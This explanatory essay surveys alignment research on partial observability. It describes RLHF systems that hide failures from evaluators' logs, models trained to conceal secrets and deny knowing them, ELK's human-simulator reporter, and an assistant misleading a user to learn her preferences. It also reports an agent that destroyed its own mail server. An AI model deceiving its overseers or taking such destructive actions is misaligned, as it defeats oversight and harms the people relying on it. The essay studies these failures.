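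The main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Take a policy that is truly the best but doesn't have the highest judged return, and another that has the highest judged return but isn't truly the best. The theorem shows that the second policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the first. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy,

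judged return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

where each term is an average over what the policy brings about. Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the judged return and lowers the true return, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up too, which means that the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation, because the judged return has risen, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification, because the true return has fallen.

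A system can be "deceptive" in this sense without intending to deceive anyone. Training might have produced System B by trying out many styles of log and reinforcing the ones people rated highly. The theorem doesn't quantify how much true return people lose. It also applies to *direct preference optimization*, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on people's choices without first fitting a separate score.

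Lang and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated task in which a program installs software and an artificial evaluator reads the log. The evaluator deducts 5 points for a failure that appears in the log and 5 + r points for a hidden one, where r is the extra penalty for concealment. But it assigns only probability p to a gap in the log being a hidden failure, so the program scores better by hiding failures whenever p × (5 + r) is less than 5. If the penalty for a hidden failure is twice the penalty for an open one, the evaluator has to assign a probability above 50% to every gap being a hidden failure to deter hiding. The trained program switched between hiding and logging exactly where the formula predicted.

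There is also some evidence from human evaluators. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp on the video. The paper also cites work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and computer programs. An evaluator can therefore miss what matters even when it is in front of her.

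### What feedback can still reveal

Now suppose the care home's designers know exactly what the relatives believe when they read each log. They might hope to work backwards from the ratings to what the relatives want. Write a for the value of an unlogged day without a fall and b for the value of an unlogged day with one. The relatives judge an empty log at 4, so the designers learn that

0.9a + 0.1b = 4

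The true values, a = 5 and b = −5, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 3 and b = 13. Relatives with the second set of values would make the same choices, so no amount of feedback can rule out the second set. A system trained on it would try to bring about falls that nobody logs.

Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for what the feedback leaves undetermined. They proved that a return function fits all the feedback if and only if it equals the true one plus a constant plus some function D with two properties. D must average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation she could receive, so that it never affects her choices. D must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, because the theory assumes the true return has this form. If only D = 0 has both properties, the feedback identifies what people want even though they see only part of what happens.

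In the care home, it would be enough to assume that a fall is equally bad whether or not anyone logs it. The logged days then fix the two values at 5 and −5, which also apply to the unlogged days. But to use the corrected values in training, the designers still need a record of what happened on the unlogged days. The theory assumes that the system observes the full state even though the evaluator doesn't, which might be true of a care home with sensors in the floor.

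In simulations of four versions of the software task, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A variant that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one success to luck because ambiguity remained. They also proved that without ambiguity, small mistakes about what the evaluator believes lead to only small mistakes about what she wants.

It is harder to find out what evaluators believe. No relative has in mind a probability for every possible week in a care home. Lang and Forré therefore suppose that people think in terms of *features*, such as falls, pain and loneliness, and value an episode by adding up its features with a weight for each. An evaluator's belief is then how much of each feature she thinks was present. Her feedback reveals the value she places on every possible episode if the features of each one can be written as a weighted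 combination of the feature amounts she believes were present, given the observations she sees.

For example, suppose the relatives conclude from every log that residents are lonely in exact proportion to how often they fall. They would then make the same choices whether they cared only about falls or only about loneliness. Their judgment of one log about a woman who never falls but has no visitors would show which they cared about. So evaluators can reveal what they value without seeing everything, as long as the cases they do understand are varied enough. Lang and Forré also proved that the designers don't need the evaluator's exact features, because a richer set that contains them also works. They suggest taking this set from the internal workings of a large pretrained model, but they call the proposal preliminary and haven't tested it.

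### Why a helpful assistant might withhold information

System B withheld information because training rewarded it for looking good. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an assistant with the same goal as the person may not always tell her everything. An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and a machine share one objective that only the person knows, so the machine has to learn it from what she does. In the partially observable version, both act, and each receives observations that the other may not have.

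By their definition, an action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have had the same effect on the world, at the same immediate reward, while giving the person more information. This excludes cases where informing her would have changed that effect or reduced that reward. One observation gives more information than another if she could have produced the second from the first herself, for example by crossing out lines in a full report.

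The first, reassuring result is that if the assistant knows nothing that the person couldn't work out from her own observations, there is always an optimal solution in which it never interferes. In one example, an assistant has to install software and can first turn on logging, which would reveal a failure. In the optimal solution it turns logging on, because the person needs to know whether to go ahead with her experiment. RLHF can reward the opposite behavior in a similar task.

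An assistant may have reason to remove information when it knows something the user doesn't. Suppose a woman is choosing from a list of ten care homes for her father, and only the assistant knows which of them can manage his medication. It can remove homes from the list but can't send her a message. The best it can do is remove the unsuitable homes, although a shorter list seems to contain less information. Emmons and colleagues explain this by considering the assistant's whole policy. If she knows that it removes exactly the unsuitable homes, she can learn from the shorter list which homes are suitable, which she couldn't learn from the full one. They proved that there is always an optimal solution without interference, when interference is judged by the whole policy in this way. They also proved that if the assistant can tell her everything it knows, it never has to remove anything. In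 practice, though, reading messages takes time, and people and machines can misunderstand each other.

An assistant might also withhold information to find out what the person wants. Suppose the assistant will later have to choose a room for the father and doesn't know whether the daughter values quiet over company. Both rooms on offer today are quiet. If it describes one as next to the lounge, her choice reveals which she cares about more. In a game that scores only the results, this can be the assistant's best move. Most people would call it lying, and the daughter might reasonably object even if her father ended up in the right room. If the two can talk freely, the assistant doesn't need to do this, because she can just say what she prefers.

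The last reason is that people make mistakes. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to two medicines, one of which is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long document gives the exact difference, while a short summary identifies only the better medicine. Suppose the daughter chooses according to the formula for unreliable evaluators, with β = 1. After reading the long document, she picks the better medicine 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average gain of 3.86. After reading the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average gain of 3.93. She gains more with the summary because she is much less likely to choose wrongly when the difference is 1.

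Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The person could see only the first, and the assistant could see the second for some of the products. When the assistant saw none of the second numbers, hiding any product made the result worse on average. The more of them it saw, the more worthwhile hiding products became. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, in effect making the choice for her.

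That last policy is good only if the assistant is right about how badly she chooses. An assistant that underestimated her would take away decisions she could have made well, and she might never find out. She also couldn't tell from a short list whether it came from a helpful assistant or from something like System B. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they withhold information and let people override it, which would have little downside in the care home example. The Berkeley thesis *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* combines these results with the findings on RLHF and with a related problem, whether an assistant that knows more than a person will let that person switch it off.

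### The guarded vault

The relatives could have learned about the falls by visiting more often, but it is harder to check whether a resident who rarely complains is in pain. An AI system may have a *world model*, an internal account of the world that it uses to predict the results of actions. Pain could be a *latent variable* in this model, a quantity that the system infers from a limp or a bad night's sleep but never observes directly. If designers could find that variable and build the objective on it, the objective would refer to the resident's pain itself, and keeping complaints out of the log would not help the system achieve it.

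*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they like. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief swap it for a fake, or make the camera show a false picture, and the footage would look just as good.

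The predictor has to represent tampering in some way to predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, so the information people need is already inside the system. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a *reporter*, a part that has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in cases they can't follow.

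At least two reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts that into human terms. For instance, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, and the translator would search those points for the diamond. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. In the simple cases a person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when people most need an accurate answer.

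In the care home, the designers would ask whether a resident is in pain. A direct translator would give the world model's own estimate, while a human simulator would give the answer a nurse would reach from the log. If the designers built an objective on the simulator's answers, the system would again be optimizing the judged return, and it would do well by keeping signs of pain out of the log.

Christiano and colleagues were hopeful because translating what the predictor already represents might be the most natural way to answer a question. But mistakes in the training data favour the simulator. If a nurse wrongly records a man as comfortable, the simulator reproduces her mistake and scores better than the translator, which gives the right answer. Christiano's group thought extra sensors were worthwhile but didn't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that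 mislead all of them at once. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case. When *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outside solutions, ARC's researchers could describe how each method they had thought of could fail.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no method that relies on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an *honest* agent, meaning one that accurately reports what it believes. This holds even if every piece of feedback during training is correct. The developers can base their feedback only on things they observe, and the agent may learn to predict how they will mark its answers.

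Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather, whose developers check its answers about wind against a second weather station. While that station works, an honest system gives the same answers as a system that predicts what the developers will mark as correct. If the station's wind gauge jams at zero, and both systems can tell from other readings that a gale is blowing, the honest system reports the gale and the other reports no wind. The developers could include jammed gauges in the training data, but only the ones they had noticed.

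The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that training usually produces the wrong kind of system. Friedl and colleagues also describe conditions under which correct feedback does reward honest answers. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that examine a system's internal workings, because they don't depend only on its behavior. Even a fully honest system can report only what it believes, and its beliefs may be wrong.

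### Recovering what a model knows

Experiments on language models suggest that they often contain correct information that doesn't appear in their answers. Many of these experiments use a *probe*, a simple formula that researchers fit to the numbers inside a model to read off a particular fact. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues, who found patterns related to truth inside models without using statements labeled true or false. It also cites evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be right, and that larger models tend to do this better.

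Some of the strongest evidence comes from Mallen and Belrose (2024), who studied "quirky" language models that had learned to make systematic errors. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), probes could recover the correct answer from inside these models even when they gave a wrong one. A care home would need something close to this if its system had information about a resident's pain but had learned to write reassuring logs.

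Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made the test harder by training models to conceal what they knew. One model learned to write replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then used various tools to try to guess the secret. Many of the tools beat simple baselines. In every setting, the best ones used only the text the model produced, so examining a model's internals isn't always better. However, the researchers had planted each secret themselves and knew what kind of thing to look for.

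One newer method, *MechELK* (2026), first locates the parts of a model that seem to hold a piece of knowledge, then changes them to check that they affect its answers, and finally uses them to bring the knowledge out. It reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This self-reported figure would leave more than a fifth of such cases undetected. Another method, *Split Personality Training*, trains a second personality inside the model to report what the model knows, on the theory that this personality has better access to that knowledge than an outside tool.

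These results make it likely that much of a model's knowledge can be recovered, but they don't yet show that anyone can tell a direct translator from a human simulator. To check a method, researchers need questions whose answers they know. On those questions, the truth matches what a well-informed person would believe, so a probe that answers correctly could have found either one. A probe for a resident's pain might match good nurses' judgments in every case that a nurse could check and still miss the pain that nurses miss.

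*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to solve this problem by using evaluators of different quality. During training, the model learns what kind of oversight it is under, and in use, developers ask it to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. In the care home, the evaluators might range from relatives who read the log to a nurse at the bedside and a doctor with a scan. Comparing their feedback would give the model some evidence about how judgments change as people see more. But none of them sees everything, so developers can't tell from the feedback whether the model has learned to report the resident's pain or only what a somewhat better-informed doctor would believe about it.

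## When the world differs from the training data

Accurate records and honest evaluators don't guarantee that a system will do good once people act on what it has learned. In a well-known case from the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and safer for them, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

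*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, in which neural networks made the best predictions. When patients who died were paired with patients who survived in one data set, the networks gave the patient who died a higher risk in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score. But another program in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

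The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, they are much more likely to die than the others.

Suppose that 25% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they stay at home and 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. (These figures are invented, apart from the 11%, which is close to the share of all patients who died in one of the project's data sets.) Doctors have put every asthma patient in intensive care, so out of 1,000 in the records, 50 died. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients. Tests on other asthma patients from the same hospitals confirm the prediction, because those patients had intensive care too. A hospital then starts sending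 home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, and of the next 1,000 asthma patients, 250 die. Deaths rise because the hospital relied on the low prediction to withdraw the care that had kept deaths low, not because either disease has changed.

The model estimates P(death | asthma), the share of asthma patients who die under the usual care. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs P(death | asthma, sent home). More records of the same kind would not help, because they contain hardly any asthma patients whom doctors sent home. Retraining would help only for a while. If the hospital retrained the model each year on the previous year's patients, the model would learn from the 250 deaths to recommend admitting asthma patients again. Their death rate would fall back to 5%, and a year later the model would recommend sending them home again.

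The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct what the networks had learned about asthma, such as removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't read the networks to find out what else needed correcting. The networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe, for example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

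Two decades later, Caruana's group returned to the project's records of 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. They trained a more readable model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has a separate graph for most of the facts, showing how each one raises or lowers the predicted risk, and it was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods it was compared with. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary of this work, adds that the old neural network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease were protective. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the readable program had produced no rules about them. If the researchers had corrected only the asthma pattern and then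 used the network, they would have put heart patients at risk.

The graphs also revealed gaps in the records. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, either because nobody had measured it or because it seemed normal. Patients who hadn't been given a certain blood test appeared to be at lower risk, presumably because doctors skipped it for patients who looked healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, very sick patients would also have no result, and the model would underestimate their risk.

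Caruana (2022) pointed out in the slides for his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It needs repair only before it guides treatment. So people checking a model need to ask how its predictions will be used as well as whether they are accurate. An accuracy check also doesn't supply the knowledge needed for the repair, which in this case came from doctors, who already knew that asthma was dangerous. Similarly, a town's system might learn that residents with dementia have few accidents at home, but not that this is because their relatives never leave them alone. If the council then moved its home helpers to other streets, only someone who knew about the relatives would see the danger.

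### What an agent must know to cope with change

A good doctor can handle some changes like these. If she moves to a ward where every patient has had a new treatment, she can still judge who is most at risk without experimenting on anyone, provided she knows how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. This knowledge is a causal model that uses probabilities rather than exact equations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent can't cope with a wide range of changes without having learned such a model.

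The changes in their theorem are *interventions*, which alter variables directly, such as curing a disease in some patients or blanking out a test result. An agent's *regret* is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. The theorem shows that if an agent's regret stays small after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The approximation improves as regret shrinks, and is exact at zero regret. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

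A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal a model. Suppose an agent has to say whether a patient has an infection, and 80% of patients on the ward do. The best answer is yes. Now suppose the agent learns that a nurse will first cure each patient with probability r. The chance of infection drops to 0.8 × (1 − r), and the best answer changes to no when r exceeds 0.375, because the chance is then below 0.5. An observer who sees only where the answer changes can calculate the original 80%. The observer can repeat the test on a ward where every patient has taken a medicine that stops coughing. If the answer still changes at 0.375, coughing doesn't cause the infection. Enough tests of this kind recover the causal model of everything that affects the agent's score.

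The theorem holds even when some variables are hidden from the agent. For example, an agent that sees only symptoms must still have learned how the underlying diseases affect one another, because it has to cope with interventions on those diseases too. The theorem also assumes the agent is told what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because coping with an unannounced change is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.

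Other assumptions are more restrictive. One is that the agent's decision can affect its score but not the things in the world that the score depends on. Estimating a patient's risk fits this assumption, but treating her doesn't, because treatment changes whether she survives. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but haven't proved it. The interventions they consider also leave out some important changes, such as a new variable appearing or a shift in which patients come to the clinic.

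The result limits what better training could have done for the pneumonia model. The hospital records are consistent with asthma protecting patients and also with intensive care protecting them. If the data can't distinguish these two causal models, no learning method can use those data alone to produce an agent that copes with both. The method would also need an experiment or outside knowledge like the doctors'.

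Richens and Everitt also suggest that the causal models in capable agents could support formal definitions of harm. These models would help, but they give only the probability of each outcome under each treatment. As the example of drugs A and B showed, those probabilities may not be enough to calculate counterfactual harm.

### General agents and hidden states

A year later, in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result, that an agent able to pursue many different goals in the same environment contains a world model, meaning a set of probabilities for what each action leads to in each state. They extract this model by giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. For example, an agent might have to aim either for at most k of the next 100 ambulances to reach a certain street within ten minutes, or for more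 than k. A good agent chooses the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large. If it switches at around 70, its choices imply that about 70% of ambulances arrive in time.

Suppose the agent can achieve goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then the error in each extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

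where P is the true probability. With n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most 0.08. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, it is at most 0.005, which is five times the probability itself. The agent could therefore meet this standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that agents needn't learn about rare events. For a protective goal this matters a lot, because fatal accidents are rare.

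This theorem assumes that the agent observes everything. The researchers say it isn't clear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such agents, including ones that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half.

Oddly, the extension covers even a world in which every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent can achieve them as well as possible by wandering at random. It needs knowledge only to make its first choice, which is between the two goals, and it may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. A penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and most protective goals do have deadlines. If the goals refer only to observations,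 the agent needn't know the underlying world at all. For example, an agent could perfectly achieve the goal "keep the fall log empty" without knowing whether anyone fell.

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens, Abel and colleagues | Cifuentes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent copes with | Interventions on any variable | Long sequences of goals | Long sequences of goals |
| Hidden variables | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
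| Actions can change what the agent's success depends on | No | Yes | Yes |
| The environment's workings can change | Yes | No | No |

The two results about goals require that the environment always works the same way, so they don't cover distribution shift. Richens, Abel and colleagues note that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For instance, an agent might plan well knowing that loneliness and poor sleep go together, but not which causes the other. If the town's doctors then prescribe sleeping pills to everyone, the agent needs to know whether poor sleep causes loneliness to predict whether people will become less lonely.

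Both results also assume that every state can be reached from every other state. This isn't true in a world where people die, because no action can bring a resident back to life. The proofs depend on goals in which the same situation recurs many times, which a fatal fall can't do for the same person. The theorems therefore give good reason to expect capable agents to know a lot about the repeatable parts of life, but less reason to expect them to know as much about the events, such as deaths, that a protective goal is mainly meant to prevent.

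### When a concept stops fitting

Even when an AI system has an accurate causal model, its goal of protecting people can be undefined in unusual cases. People and AI systems both learn the words "alive", "person" and "harm" from ordinary cases. In those cases a person's breathing, heartbeat and consciousness all stop within minutes of one another, so it makes little difference which of them "alive" refers to. But a ventilator can keep a woman's lungs moving and her heart beating after her brain has permanently stopped working. Many countries' laws count her as dead, but some families disagree. A system whose job is to keep residents alive has to treat her as either alive or dead.

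de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world, which he called its *ontology*, with a better one. If its goal refers to things in the old model, the goal may have no meaning in the new one, and the agent can't plan until someone or something resolves this *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

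One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it.

His own method translates states of the new model into states of the old one, then applies the old goal. The translation should make the two models match as closely as possible. The agent should get nearly the same prediction whether it works directly in the new model or translates into the old model, predicts there and translates back. Both models should also predict similar sensor readings. He tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions and then discovers has five. The method matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle position about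 equally between the two old middle positions. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. The case of the woman on the ventilator shows a deeper problem. The split in the corridor did no harm because both old middle positions were worth nothing. But if a translation made the woman half alive and half dead, the objective would count her as half a life, and neither her family nor her doctors believe she is that. The translation also depends on what the sensors record. If the system receives her pulse every second and a neurologist's report once, the old state "alive" predicts nearly all of its data. The system would then probably classify her as alive, for reasons that have little to do with why people value life.

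The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a more general version of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He argued that people's values are about latent variables in their own models of the world. A mother infers her son's happiness from his face and voice, but she wants him to be happy in fact, whatever she believes. Since "happy" is a variable in her model, to help her, an AI system has to find out what in the world, if anything, it corresponds to.

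Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to what a person values. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. A system that used this person's model of the world would make bad predictions, but a better model would contain no ghosts for the value to refer to. Suppose a widow wants her late husband to be at peace, and the system's model contains no afterlife. The system could ignore her wish, try to make her feel that he is at peace, or see that someone tends his grave. A more accurate model won't determine which of these she would want.

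Wentworth argued that asking people to rank possible actions doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences and some actions may not fit into their models of the world at all. A medieval farmer, for example, could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering. Watching how people behave doesn't solve it either. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers, but if none of her choices will ever affect them, her behavior won't show that she cares.

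Wentworth saw some hope of solving the problem. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern found all over the world, and examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. Even an alien with a very different model would probably notice the pattern. Pain and hunger may be similar, since they help to predict a great deal about how people behave. "Dignity" and "a good death" look harder to identify this way. Language models have learned these words from how people use them, so their concepts are probably closer to people's than those of the agents Wentworth had in mind. But learning how people use a word in ordinary cases doesn't settle what they would want in a case they disagree about.

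### Extending a concept

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has worked on how a system should handle such cases. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features or concepts a system relies on shift as the world changes. *Concept extrapolation* is the ability to extend a concept safely from the situation that defined it to a more general one. The AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the examples of extending "mass" from everyday physics to special relativity and deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. In a collection of posts also titled *Concept Extrapolation*, Armstrong mentions the extreme case of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. He argues that training data are never sufficient, so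 a system has to extrapolate, and that people can do this to some degree.

Physicists could test their extension of "mass" by experiment, but no experiment shows whether the new snack is a hot dog, and people can simply decide. This difference matters for protective goals because "person" is like "hot dog", and much more depends on what counts as a person.

Suppose engineers could one day simulate a dying resident's brain on a computer. The simulation talks like him and remembers his childhood, but it has no body, and the engineers can pause or copy it. If it is a person, switching it off may be killing, and a system whose goal is to maximize the number of living residents could raise its count by running a thousand copies. Such a system scores highest under whichever meaning of "person" is easiest to satisfy, so optimization favors the extensions of the concept that people have thought about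 least.

Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on this. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a discussion with readers in March 2022, Armstrong quoted the company's view that extrapolating values is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. The basic idea is to consider more than one meaning of the training data. Suppose designers try to teach a system to make people happy by showing it videos of happy people. Making more such videos fits the training data better than making people happy does, but a safer system would recognise that its designers may have wanted it to make people happy, and would pursue both goals.

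A system that combines possible goals by averaging them, weighted by probability, can still follow an unlikely one if the value at stake under that goal is large enough. Suppose the town can pay either for nurses, who would save 40 residents, or for computers that would run 1,000 copies of one man. If the system gives a 10% probability to the view that copies count as people, the computers have an expected value of 100 lives, so it chooses them over the nurses.

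One questioner in the discussion doubted that extrapolation could work at all. The questioner imagined people training an AI system only on rooms that are empty except for a chessboard, and telling it which rooms are better. The system learns this perfectly and then goes outside. The people can't review everything it encounters there or understand all the concepts it forms, and they believe their data covered everything morally important. The example uses a chessboard because anyone who tries to imagine a value missing from the data has already thought of it, and automatically imagines that the data include it. If the system knew that some values were missing, it could act on those it knew and risk damaging the others. It could also wait, but there might always be more to learn.

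The reply was that a system which knows how easily people's values can be damaged would be much more cautious, and would therefore extrapolate differently. Caution would probably reduce the damage, but it wouldn't supply the missing value, because the system couldn't learn from the chess rooms that people outside need to eat. The questioner seems right on this narrow point.

A language model, though, is trained on far more than a chess room. Its training data mention nearly everything that people have cared about enough to write down, so few values will be missing completely. Values are also connected, so a system that knows a man loves his weekly fishing trip can predict that he would hate to lose his driving license. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of a person's values from a limited sample the *value generalization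 problem*, and looks to the structure of those values for an answer. This approach should work best for values that serve other values and worst for questions that people have never had to face, such as whether they want copies of themselves to exist, because they may not have an opinion yet.

Evidence on how well current language models extend values to unfamiliar cases is mixed. The studies of simulated individuals found that a model can come close to a person's answers to familiar survey questions and still predict the same kind of person poorly in situations that the person has never described. Those studies tested whether models could predict values. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had to act on them, by choosing between obeying its owner and keeping a secret for someone else. The agent destroyed its own mail server, so its owner could no longer use it either. It could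 have taken the much milder step of asking the other person to change a password.

*Agents of Chaos* attributes the failure to a lack of common sense about how an action affects the rest of a system. It compares this with early rule-based programs, which needed explicit rules for everything that an action would change or leave unchanged. That explanation may be right, but a current model would very likely answer correctly if asked whether an owner can still use a mail server after an agent deletes it. The agent may have had the knowledge and failed to use it when two values conflicted. The incident shows that an agent can take both values seriously and still choose an extreme way to satisfy one of them, but a single incident can't establish which explanation is correct or how often such failures happen.

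### Proofs of safety inside a model

Some researchers hope to rule out such actions by proving that a plan is safe before a system carries it out. Richens, Abel and colleagues list several proposals for doing this, including one from Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024, and note that they require an accurate model of how the agent and its environment will behave. The proof also needs a precise definition of safety. It shows that, if the model is correct, the plan meets that definition in every situation the model allows, or fails with at most some small probability.

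Suppose the town's system controls the heating in a block of flats. The model includes the boilers, the insulation and every outdoor temperature down to −15°C, and the safety condition is that no flat falls below 16°C. A proof that this condition holds would cover every sequence of weather within that range, including many that have never occurred, while ordinary testing could only sample them. For well-understood machinery this is a strong guarantee, and it holds whether or not the system's intentions are good.

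The guarantee doesn't apply if the temperature falls to −22°C or if the builder recorded insulation that he never installed. It also doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. If a boiler leaks carbon monoxide, everyone in the block could die while the temperature stays at 20°C, and the proof would still be correct. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many different things, including systems that generate video, and that a model needs to capture only selected properties relevant to its purpose. A proof about a model that predicts only video covers only what the camera will show.

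The effect of a possibly wrong model is easy to calculate:

chance of harm = P(model right) × P(harm if right) + P(model wrong) × P(harm if wrong)

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the model is wrong in some way that matters, and that the chance of harm is then 10%. The total risk is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the case where the model is wrong. Strengthening the proof's limit to one in a billion would make almost no difference, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would nearly halve the risk.

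Richens, Abel and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help because it gives a way to extract a model from any sufficiently capable agent, and the model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. This could be useful in fields where an agent knows more than any person. But the method recovers common events better than rare ones, and a proof of safety mostly concerns rare ones. People would also need to know that the agent was capable enough, and they could not tell from its success in familiar conditions whether its model holds in new ones. The safety condition must also use concepts that people understand. A perfect model of the ventilator patient's body could show that her heart will keep beating for a year, and her family could still disagree about whether that keeps her safe.

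A system can check some of a proof's assumptions while the plan is running. A thermometer on the roof could trigger an alarm at −15°C, and the council could open a heated hall before the flats get cold. Such checks are inexpensive and probably worth having wherever someone relies on a proof, but they work only for assumptions that someone has written down and a sensor can test. If a tenant closes his radiator valves because he is afraid of the bill, and his flat has no thermometer, the system will still calculate that he is warm.

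## Chat systems that try to prevent suicide

Some people tell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT that they want to die. The companies that run these chatbots want them to notice, avoid making things worse and direct the user to people who can help. Chatbots already pursue this protective goal on a very large scale, with far less information than the imagined town system has. A chatbot receives what the user types, and sometimes notes from earlier conversations, but normally nothing from the user's home, doctor or family. Suppose a woman writes at two in the morning that she is tired of everything. She may have a newborn who won't sleep, or she may have decided to end her life. The chatbot receives the same sentence in either case and can tell which is true only if she writes more.

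A chat system also can't check what a user tells it. If a user says she is a nurse and asks how much of a common medicine is dangerous, she may be a nurse, a worried parent or someone planning an overdose. OpenAI trains its models to refuse the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest cautiously, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A reply might describe the signs of poisoning and say whom to call, without naming a dose. That would give a parent most of what she needs but would be somewhat less useful to a nurse.

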